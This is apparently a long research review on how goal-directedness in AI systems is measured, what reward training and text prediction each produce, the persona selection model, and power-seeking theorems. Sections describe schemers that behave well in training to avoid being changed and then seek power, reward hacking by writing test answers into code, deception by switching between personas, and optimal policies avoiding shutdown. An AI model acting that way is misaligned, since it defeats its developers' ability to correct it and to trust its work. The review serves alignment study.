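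Language-model agents don't fit neatly on either side. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because it is easy to tell a human that an action now has a different effect. An evaluator can do the same with a language-model agent, for example by stating in the prompt that a familiar command now deletes files instead of copying them. If the agent changes its plan accordingly, it has adapted without retraining. How reliably a given model does this needs to be tested and may vary from task to task.

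### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Kenton's algorithm determines only whether a system is an agent, and it requires the modeller to label certain variables as "mechanisms", the rules that govern the other variables. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that whether a situation contains an agent can then depend on those labels. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is a number that measures how well one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a particular utility function, compared with guessing at random.

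A utility function alone doesn't predict what a system will do, because the system might pursue it well or badly. For each average utility that is possible in the task, MEG therefore uses the most random policy that achieves exactly that average. (The E in MEG stands for entropy, a measure of randomness.) Using this policy adds no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and its competence.

When there is one decision, these policies choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy is completely random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. In longer tasks the formula is similar, but the expected utility gives way to a value that also takes later decisions into account. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is then

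MEG_U(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where the sum runs over the system's decisions, d is the action it takes, s is what it observes, n is the number of available actions and π_β is the model policy. The average E is over what the system actually does. The last term subtracts the score of a random guess.

In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Let the utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A model mouse goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which is 0.8 when β = log 2. With natural logarithms, this model's average score on the real mouse's moves is

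0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

and a random guess scores log ½ = −0.69. So the mouse has a MEG of −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, and its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. The search over β matters because overconfident predictions are costly. A model that put the chance of going to the cheese at 0.99 would score −0.93 on the 0.8 mouse, which is worse than guessing.

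MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties that a measure of goal-directedness should have. One is that multiplying the utilities by a non-zero number or adding a constant to them does not change the score. An older method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, lacks this property. If a researcher simply feeds it a utility function, a mouse that always takes the cheese looks more goal-directed when all the utilities are doubled.

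MEG is 0 for a system that acts completely at random, and it reaches its maximum, the sum of log n over all decisions, when the system follows the only optimal policy. This maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a system that scores high on a long task isn't necessarily more goal-directed than one that scores low on a short task. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading MEG as an amount of evidence, which a larger task gives more opportunity to collect. MEG is also 0 for any utility that the system's decisions can't affect.

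A policy also gets the maximum score if no other policy does as badly on the utility function. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs to it. This makes sense if the question is whether the mouse's results are an accident. A user who wants to tell the two mice apart can add a minus sign to any score where the system does worse than chance.

Observers often don't know which utility function to test. In that case, MEG can take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as every function of the variables the observer cares about. For this version, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions can influence a distant outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. An observer who suspects that a system has a long-term goal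 can therefore look for evidence of instrumental goals in its nearer-term effects.

One test of MEG used CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it one square further up. It receives a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. One experiment degraded policies by replacing a growing share of their best moves with random ones. MEG measured for the true reward was 2.4 when 10% of those moves were replaced and 0.2 when 50% were. When a small neural network searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, MEG fell from 26.1 to 2.9 over the same range.

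The other experiment kept the policies optimal and made the task easier by enlarging the goal:

| Goal squares along each edge | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a bigger goal, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. The score for the true reward falls by more than half, although it rises slightly at the last step. The other score stays high because the optimal policies always head for the nearest part of the goal, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts them better than the true reward does. The search for such a function may settle on one that isn't the best, so its result is a lower limit and can be worse than the true reward's score, as in the first row.

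An optimal policy scores 37.8, but one that moves randomly a tenth of the time scores only 2.4. This is probably because MEG's model policies make most of their mistakes where mistakes do little harm, whereas the test policies made them just as often beside the cliff. Two systems with the same goal and similar skill could therefore score very differently if one of them makes mistakes of a kind that the model policies rarely make.

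### The choice of variables

MEG's most serious limit for language models is that the score depends on which variables the observer chooses to measure a policy against. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score when measured against its own actions because, as in Shah's construction, some utility function rewards exactly those actions. A language model that always outputs the most probable token has a deterministic policy, so it would get the maximum whether it was proving a theorem or repeating one word. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model against its own text would reveal little.

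MEG avoids the problem only when the observer defines the utility function over the effects of the system's actions, not the actions themselves. For an agent that writes software, these effects might include whether the program passes its tests. The utility function must also include the user's instruction. An agent that buys tickets for whichever film its user names will seem to have no preference among films, and its consistency appears only if the utility function covers the instruction and the purchase together.

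Leaving out a relevant variable is just as misleading. A recommendation system might steer its users' opinions to make them easier to predict, and an observer who recorded only which articles the users opened could miss this. A low score therefore means the chosen variables contain little evidence of a goal, but the system may still have one.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measure of agency depends on such choices. They start from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. In their view, whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior commitment by the observer, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

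An agent's boundary might include all of a neural network or only its last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. Their method can describe a standard RL design, in which one component chooses actions using feedback from another, as two agents with different goals or, in less detail, as a single agent. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having that temperature as its goal. A policy that maps each situation to a fixed action is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires changing the mapping.

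Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work. Their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary seems too strong, because some frames predict a system much better than others, and they mention predictive power as a way to choose. Their argument does support Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts that goal-directedness is a single quantity independent of the observer. But observers who agree on a boundary and a set of variables can still discover that one system scores higher than another.

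Where to draw the boundary between a language-model agent and its environment is a practical question. An evaluator could draw it around the model alone, around the model with its prompt and tools, or around the company that trains it. A goal that exists only in the prompt belongs to the agent if the boundary includes the prompt, but to the environment if it includes only the model.

### What behaviour leaves open

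Even with the variables settled, behaviour may not reveal the goal that produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied a machine that tries to learn what a human wants. They describe the human as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the human's biases and mistakes. The machine sees only the resulting policy, which they assume it knows completely, so further observation can't help.

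For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. A mouse that always goes to the cheese may want cheese and plan well. It may want to avoid cheese but always choose the worst action for that goal. Or it may have a planner that sends it to the cheese regardless of what it wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy. An explanation that rewards exactly the actions taken, with a planner that picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward, needs little more than that. A sensible account of a human's desires and biases is longer, and reversing both its reward function and its planner gives an explanation that is almost as short. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language for measuring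 length, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

They conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about the planner that cannot come from observation. Orseau's test and MEG both assume that the system is a good planner that makes random mistakes. With this assumption, the data can favour one goal over another. But if the system has systematic biases, these measures may assign it the wrong goal, or give the right goal a low score.

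Knowing the goal would still not be enough to predict the system's behaviour in every environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes generous assumptions: the observer knows what the system is maximising, the system always picks what it believes to be best, and it has learned exactly what its decisions do in its training environment. But the observer doesn't know what the system believes about other environments.

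In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Two-fifths of its patients have good blood pressure. Among these, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The hospital now gives every patient a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. For the three-fifths whose blood pressure was poor before, the training data don't show how well either treatment will work under the new drug. The AI could therefore expect an overall success rate anywhere from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1, and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI prefers.

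Bellot and colleagues prove that in such cases an observer can rule out a decision only if the highest value the system might expect from that decision is below the lowest it might expect from some alternative. If nine-tenths of the patients had started with good blood pressure, with the same success rates, the ranges would have been 0.9 to 1 for treatment 1 and 0.45 to 0.55 for the other, and the AI would certainly have chosen treatment 1. So prediction works best when the new conditions were already common in training. MacDermott and colleagues point out that MEG has the same weakness, because it describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different parts of the environment.

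### Which systems researchers can measure

To compute MEG, a researcher needs to list the relevant variables, run other policies in the same environment and work out what an ideal agent would do there. All three are possible in small simulated worlds such as CliffWorld. The first two are possible in board games, since a computer can play out any policy by the rules. Go has far too many positions for an exact calculation, so a researcher would have to estimate MEG for AlphaZero.

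The same calculation could be done for a language-model agent in a small enough world. For example, in the mazes where Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a MEG score against the agent's position would be meaningful for the model with that prompt, in mazes of that kind.

A base model that only continues text has no environment to affect, so it can be measured only against its own output. Agents that work for days on the open internet affect so much that nobody can list the relevant variables, calculate the best policy or rerun the world with a different one. Kenton's idea is easier to apply to these agents than any of the numerical scores. An evaluator can build a test environment, change what one action does, tell the agent about the change and see whether it finds another way to the same result.

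## Theory: what training on reward and training on text each produce

MEG and the other formal measures score a finished policy regardless of how it was produced, while the selection claim is about the training that produced it. Training a model to predict text favours different behaviour from training it to earn reward, even when both start from the same demonstrations.

### One choice under three objectives

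Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between two actions, picking A 70% of the time and B 30%. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0.

A model that learns by imitation gives A some probability q. Its penalty each time is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the demonstrator took, so its average penalty is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A model that gave A a probability of 0.99 would score 1.39, because the demonstrator picks B three times in ten and the model gives B a probability of only 0.01. The ideal imitator therefore copies the 70/30 split. It earns an average reward of 0.7, but reward plays no part in the calculation.

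If training instead maximises the average reward, which is q, the ideal policy has q = 1, so it always picks A, whatever the demonstrator did.

Post-training often combines the two. Developers start from the imitator's policy, p₀, and look for the policy p that maximises

J(p) = average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from p₀. It is the average of log(p / p₀) over the actions that p takes. The number β works the opposite way from the β in MEG: here a large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution:

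p(a) = p₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where r(a) is the reward for action a, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 1, A has a weight of 0.7 × e = 1.90 and B has 0.3, so A gets 1.90/2.20, or 86%. This policy scores J = 0.79, compared with 0.70 for staying at 70/30 and 0.64 for always picking A. At β = 0.2, the weight of A rises to 0.7 × e⁵ = 104, and A gets 99.7%.

| Ideal result of | Probability of A | MEG for the reward |
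|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 70% | 0.08 |
| Reward with a penalty, β = 1 | 86% | 0.30 |
| Reward with a penalty, β = 0.2 | 99.7% | 0.67 |
| Reward alone | 100% | 0.69 |

The last column gives MacDermott and colleagues' measure, with the reward as the utility function. Even the imitator gets a positive score, although its training did not use the reward, because the demonstrator happened to favour the rewarded action. A positive score alone therefore does not establish the selection claim.

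Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. The evidence favours A over B by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1, and by 148 to 1 at β = 0.2. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to rewards from human preferences and to rewards from automatic checks, which differ only in where r comes from. On this reading, a model with a little RL is still much like a text predictor, but its predictions are conditioned on its output scoring well.

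How much of the starting policy survives depends on β, the rewards and the starting probabilities. Suppose there is a third action, C, a way of cheating that earns a reward of 2 but that the starting policy picks only once in a million tries. The ideal policy picks C 0.02% of the time at β = 0.2 and 99.9% of the time at β = 0.05. Real training may not reach the ideal policy even with a tiny β, because the algorithm can only reinforce actions that the model tries, and it may never try C.

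Developers also stop training long before it reaches any ideal. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance. The penalty yields more of the measured reward, but no more of what the developers wanted. The formula therefore shows which way training pushes a model, but is a poor guide to where a particular model ends up.

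### What reward leaves in the network

A network can have the always-A policy, which maximises reward, without trying to get reward. In the simplest RL algorithms, called policy-gradient methods, the network takes an action and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make that action more probable, in proportion to the reward. Taking A therefore makes A more likely, while taking B changes nothing because its reward is 0. The reward only sets the size of each adjustment, and the network may never represent it.

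Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised for from what it optimises for. A bottle cap is optimised for keeping water in a bottle, because a designer searched for a shape that would do this, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They call a system an "optimiser" only if it runs a search internally, and they stress that one can't tell this from behaviour alone.

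Training might nevertheless produce a network that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and its objective the mesa-objective. The developers choose only the base objective, which training uses to compare networks. The mesa-objective is whatever the search inside the network optimises for, and it only has to produce good scores in training.

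Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent will skilfully navigate to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who may decide not to have children. They offer the comparison as an illustration and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. They also assume that a network that searches will have a consistent objective, but admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

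*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a trained policy can competently pursue the wrong thing. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and nothing else earned any reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

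Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They define it using the agent and device explanations of Orseau and colleagues. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy earns little reward in the new conditions, but a goal still explains its actions better than a fixed rule does. An agent that could no longer jump would also have failed, but that would be a capability failure.

Some levels put the coin in the agent's path, so the number of coins an agent collects may not show whether it was seeking them. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The standard agent kept moving right after passing a coin, so the gap may reflect only some skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

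More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then got coins anywhere in the level. The reward was the same in all these experiments, so the reward function alone didn't determine what the agents learned to pursue.

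CoinRun is strong evidence against inferring a system's goal from its reward, but it isn't evidence of a mesa-optimiser. The agents may have had only a strong habit of moving right, with no internal search. They may not even have had a single learned proxy, because in Langosco's system the actor, which chose the moves, had learned to go in a particular direction, while the critic, which estimated future reward, had learned to value a particular location.

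Turner (2022) goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that RL will generally not produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In the essay's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's active computations when the reward arrives concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. A robot that later works out what the button does has no trained tendency to press it. If it cares about rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to care about the button.

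Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward, even if such an agent would get the most, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. Some theorems guarantee that an RL algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they require the agent to explore far more than a real one would.

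Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods without a learned model of the world, and left open what would happen if RL began from a language model. In that case, the model has already read about reward and about AI systems that seek it, so reasoning such as "this answer will get a high score" can occur early in RL, and training can reinforce it. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though still not the expected result. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's view that a broad range of RL algorithms do optimise reward.

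Cases of "reward hacking" don't settle this dispute. A coding model may write the expected test answers into its program, which then passes the tests but is useless. The model may have been aiming at the reward or at passing the tests, or it may just have repeated a trick that worked before. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to create situations where passing the tests and getting the reward don't go together.

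### Several motives behind one behaviour

Turner and gwern disagree about which of several possible motives training will produce. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, put the candidates into one framework. They define a "cognitive pattern" as any computation in the network that influences what the network does. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. They then draw a causal diagram from the system's actions, through the reward, to a pattern's influence once developers deploy the system, and ask which motives would gain the most influence.

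Three kinds of motive all produce the always-A policy in the example, so they earn the same reward. A reward-seeker picks A because A earns reward. A schemer wants some outcome after deployment, such as maximizing the number of paperclips in the long run, and picks A to avoid being changed by training. A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives and habits, perhaps including "pick A in tasks like this", that together happen to earn full reward.

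Developers can't distinguish the three from records of behaviour in training, but they might be able to from behaviour in other situations. They could credibly offer a system high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train this tendency away. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because it wants to be deployed unchanged. After deployment, a schemer would probably try to gain power, as instrumental convergence suggests, while a kludge might keep behaving much as it did in training.

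The motives developers intend often don't earn the most reward. If a test contains a mistake, a model motivated to write correct code will fail it, while a model motivated to pass tests will write the wrong answer and earn more reward. Developers can fix the reward, or they can change the training instructions to permit the behaviour that earns reward, so that an obedient model loses no reward by following them.

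Mallen and Shlegeris expect the motive that training produces to depend on what was likely at the start as well as on score, as in the formula for penalised RL, so they don't expect training to find the highest-scoring motive. They list several considerations that favour different motives. Imitation of human text favours motives like those people have. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to store than a long list of habits, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. The number of possible long-term goals also favours schemers, since each such goal would make a schemer. But a schemer has to work out on each occasion why good behaviour serves its goal, and training may favour quicker routes to the same action.

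Variety in training matters here, as it did in CoinRun. Narrow habits fail whenever the model is given a new kind of task, and each failure pushes training towards strengthening something more general. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one habit for each may be enough.

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that some kludge fits any behaviour, because it can include a separate motive for each action, as with Shah's utility function. The framework therefore makes predictions only with added assumptions about which motives are likely. It also treats training as a single comparison between patterns, but early accidents may decide the result. A model caught cheating a few times at the start of training may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. Developers also test their models and revise the training, which puts a plain reward-seeker at a disadvantage and may favour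 a schemer that can pass the tests.

### Text prediction and modelled authors

The 70/30 split could have come from one person who chooses at random each time, or from a crowd in which 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B. In both cases, the ideal imitator gives A a probability of 70% on the first choice. After seeing one A, it keeps that probability at 70% for the random chooser but raises it to 100% for a member of the crowd, because a member who picks A once always picks A.

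Human text comes from millions of authors who want and believe different things. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of author wrote the text. In 2022 many AI safety researchers adopted a "simulator" view of base models based on this. On this view, the model is like a set of physical laws, and the characters in its text are like objects that move according to those laws. The characters may pursue goals, but the same model can equally well produce a hero, a villain or a weather report. Better prediction doesn't require characters with better plans, since an excellent predictor also predicts foolish people accurately.

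Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each listing ten statements that its author believed. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed everything in both sets, even where the two contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network to predict this text without giving it any information about who wrote each article.

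The articles that the network then produced contradicted each other. Individually, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and the remaining 36% only with the third. A probe on the network's activations after five statements identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to the average for articles by the first kind of author, 89% of what it wrote came from that author's beliefs, so the network was using this information. Andreas also describes an older network, trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether a review was favourable. Setting that unit high or low changed the tone of what the network wrote.

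Andreas concludes that the encyclopedia network as a whole isn't an agent with beliefs, although it can act like one when given the right internal state. Similarly, an ideal imitator of the crowd reproduces its members' differing preferences between A and B, but that doesn't mean the imitator itself prefers either.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) gives an example from the game of 20 questions. A person who picks an object for others to guess has it in mind throughout. A chatbot playing the same part needn't have settled on anything. Each answer rules out some objects, and at the end the model can name any object that fits all its answers. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's role works the same way, with a set of possible characters that shrinks as the conversation goes on. They don't claim that the network explicitly represents these characters.

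The term "simulator" can mislead if it suggests that the network runs a small copy of the world, or that its abilities are limited to those of the people who wrote its training text. A web page might list large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The page's author could make the list by multiplying primes, but a model has to factorise each number to predict the primes that follow it. Training on text can therefore require abilities that none of the writers had.

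### One claim at two prices

Modelling many authors well conflicts with coherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) makes this conflict exact using a body of text by two equally common authors. The first always asserts a certain claim and the second always denies it. They also tend to write in different styles. The first uses style 1 with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and style 2 otherwise, and the second does the reverse.

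Let ρ be 0.4, so that each author uses their usual style 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, text in style 1 comes from the first author with probability 0.7. A perfect text predictor therefore assigns the claim a probability of 0.7 after a question in style 1, and 0.3 after the same question in style 2.

A trader can treat these probabilities as prices for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. The trader asks in style 1 and sells the model a ticket at 0.7, then asks in style 2 and buys one back at 0.3. The payouts cancel if the claim is true and neither ticket pays if it is false, so the trader keeps 0.4 either way. In general, the sure profit is ρ. More text or a larger network won't remove this profit, because the model is already the best possible predictor.

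Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor makes no error when it answers the two versions of the question differently, since style is evidence about who wrote a passage, and points out that each answer is coherent by itself. But when a user asks the question, the user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim, and training on text alone doesn't teach the model that the two versions should get the same answer. The result therefore shows that a perfect simulator of many authors can't also be a single agent with one set of beliefs, but it doesn't show that prediction is irrational.

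Dragonevskiy also tested real models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Their probabilities were close to coherent when the questions kept one format, but a trader could guarantee profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked by trading across formats or between a claim and its negation. Training against a simulated trader greatly reduced these profits. In half of the first runs, however, the model achieved this by giving uninformative answers. Preventing that required an added term that rewarded accurate probabilities.

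Post-training can also shrink the gap by making one author much more likely than the other. If the first author has a prior probability of 0.99 instead of 0.5, the same calculation gives 0.996 in style 1 and 0.977 in style 2, and the sure profit falls from 0.4 to about 0.02. A text predictor that nearly always predicts the same character comes close to having one set of beliefs.

### The persona selection model

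In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this account, users mostly interact with the Assistant, and its beliefs and goals explain what the system does, much as a character's motives explain the events of a novel, even if the underlying network has no goals.

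The best evidence for the persona view comes from cases where training generalises in surprising ways. Researchers trained models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it, and some of these models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. On the persona view, training on an answer makes the model more like a character who would give that answer, and someone who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious in other ways too. The effect disappeared when users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, which made writing the same code a sign of obedience. In another experiment, a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states.

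Other evidence comes from network activations. One study of the insecure-code effect found a feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. A separate study found a direction in activation space that separates assistant-like characters from others. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may be better at finding features left over from pretraining than features that post-training created, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

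Critics object that supporters of the persona view could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the view would also have seemed to fit if the models trained on it had stayed friendly. Marks replied that the training examples looked malicious, not just careless. The bird names are harder to dismiss, but successful predictions made in advance would be more convincing than either case.

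Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of agency in the system. In the "operating system" view, at one extreme, the network runs the Assistant character and has no aims of its own. In the "shoggoth" view, at the other extreme, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them.

The router view falls between these views and holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character lies, so studying the characters' motives would miss the deception.

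An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives some evidence against the simplest version of the operating system view. Researchers wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks: a probability problem for heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. They stopped just before the result and let the model continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the model systematically favoured the task the Assistant prefers, whereas its base model usually gave each side about 50%. A pure predictor of coin flips would have no such bias. The network may have acquired the preference itself, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters it writes, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

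Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the persona to account for most of a model's agency. Post-training may mainly bring out abilities the base model already had, and adapting an existing character is easier than building a new kind of agent from nothing. Both reasons weaken as developers use more RL, since programs like AlphaZero show that RL can produce skilled goal-seeking without human characters to draw on. The researchers did not find that the persona view predicted less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could become much less useful.

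Long RL on difficult tasks might also keep the Assistant but distort it until it resembles no character in the original text. The distinction between network and persona would then be much less useful. In the 70/30 example, p₀ should dominate the result if the persona view is right, whereas exp(r/β) can overwhelm it under the behavioural selection model. The two views differ on how far training has gone, which experimenters can study by testing one model at several stages of training.

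### Maximisers built from predictors

*Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes how developers can turn a sequence model, such as a text predictor, from an imitator into a maximiser without changing its training objective. They train it on records of situations, actions and rewards. A program then uses the model to predict how much future reward would follow each possible action, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. In the running example, a perfect predictor of the records predicts a reward of 1 after A and 0 after B, so the program always picks A. Another method, which needs less computation, uses the model to predict which action would come before a reward of 1, and this also gives A.

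The same predictor can therefore produce a 70/30 policy or a 100/0 policy, depending on the program around it. The internal-computation claim is also true of the predictor and program together by construction, because ordinary code carries out the search.

A detailed comment on the proposal explains that this recipe requires good predictions about actions that the records don't cover well. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that taking a ten-dollar note will yield nothing and taking a five-dollar note will yield five dollars. The program takes the five, so it never discovers the mistake. The records may also come from people who knew more than the program does. If sick people go to the doctor and healthy people don't, a program that naively learns from these records may stay at home, because staying at home is a sign of good health. Making the program try random actions during training helps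 with the first problem. Solving the second requires data or assumptions about what happens to people who act without knowing their own condition.

Most language-model agents instead sample their next words, as an imitator does. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that such systems are agents in the ordinary sense. They argue that we can attribute plans or goals to an agent only if we can tell it apart from its surroundings, follow it through a task, recognise it on another occasion, and describe it without contradiction.

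They trace the difficulties to four properties of language models. The model keeps no record between calls, so any memory has to come from text that the surrounding software feeds back in. It samples its output, so the same request can lead to different actions. Small changes in wording can change what it does. And it deals with the world only through text, which may leave out or distort what matters. They think a longer history or a memory file helps, but that whoever edits the file can then change the agent's commitments.

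These properties are a bigger problem for some formal descriptions than for others. Random choice is no problem for MEG, but it conflicts with strict maximisation, because a system that picks A 70% of the time and B 30% maximises expected utility only if A and B are equally good. A lack of stored memory matters less when the whole history of the task is in the prompt. Sensitivity to wording is more serious, because if an agent's apparent goal changes when someone rephrases the task without changing its meaning, no single utility function over the results describes what it does. How often this happens varies between systems and tasks, and Perrier and Bennett ask developers to measure it before, during and after deployment.

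## Power-seeking: the theorems and the tests on trained models

The best-known prediction from the formal models is that agents with very different goals will tend to avoid shutdown and gain power. Steve Omohundro conjectured this in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it into the instrumental convergence thesis. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of it for optimal policies in MDPs. Language models don't follow optimal policies, so the case for extending the prediction to them depends on later theorems with weaker assumptions and on tests on trained models.

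### Shutdown or a hub

Suppose a system starts in a state with two exits. One leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a hub from which the system can move to any of three other end states. Once the system enters an end state, including shutdown, it stays there for good. Each of the four end states has a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the system collects the reward of its current state at every step.

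If the system cares about the far future almost as much as the present, its best policy is to head for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie beyond the hub, so the optimal policy takes the hub in three cases out of four. The system usually avoids shutdown, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because most of the end states it might prefer are elsewhere.

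The result depends on the discount factor, γ. If the hub also has a random reward, and all the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the hub is the better choice with probability 1/2 + γ/4. A system with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead and chooses the hub half the time. At γ = 0.9, it chooses the hub 72.5% of the time.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly how well an optimal policy could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

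POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest return available from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With evenly spread rewards, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

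The theorem doesn't require independent rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and a state beyond the hub gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" to mean most of the ways of rearranging any given reward function's rewards among the states. The count doesn't change what we should predict when we already know that the actual reward function favours shutdown.

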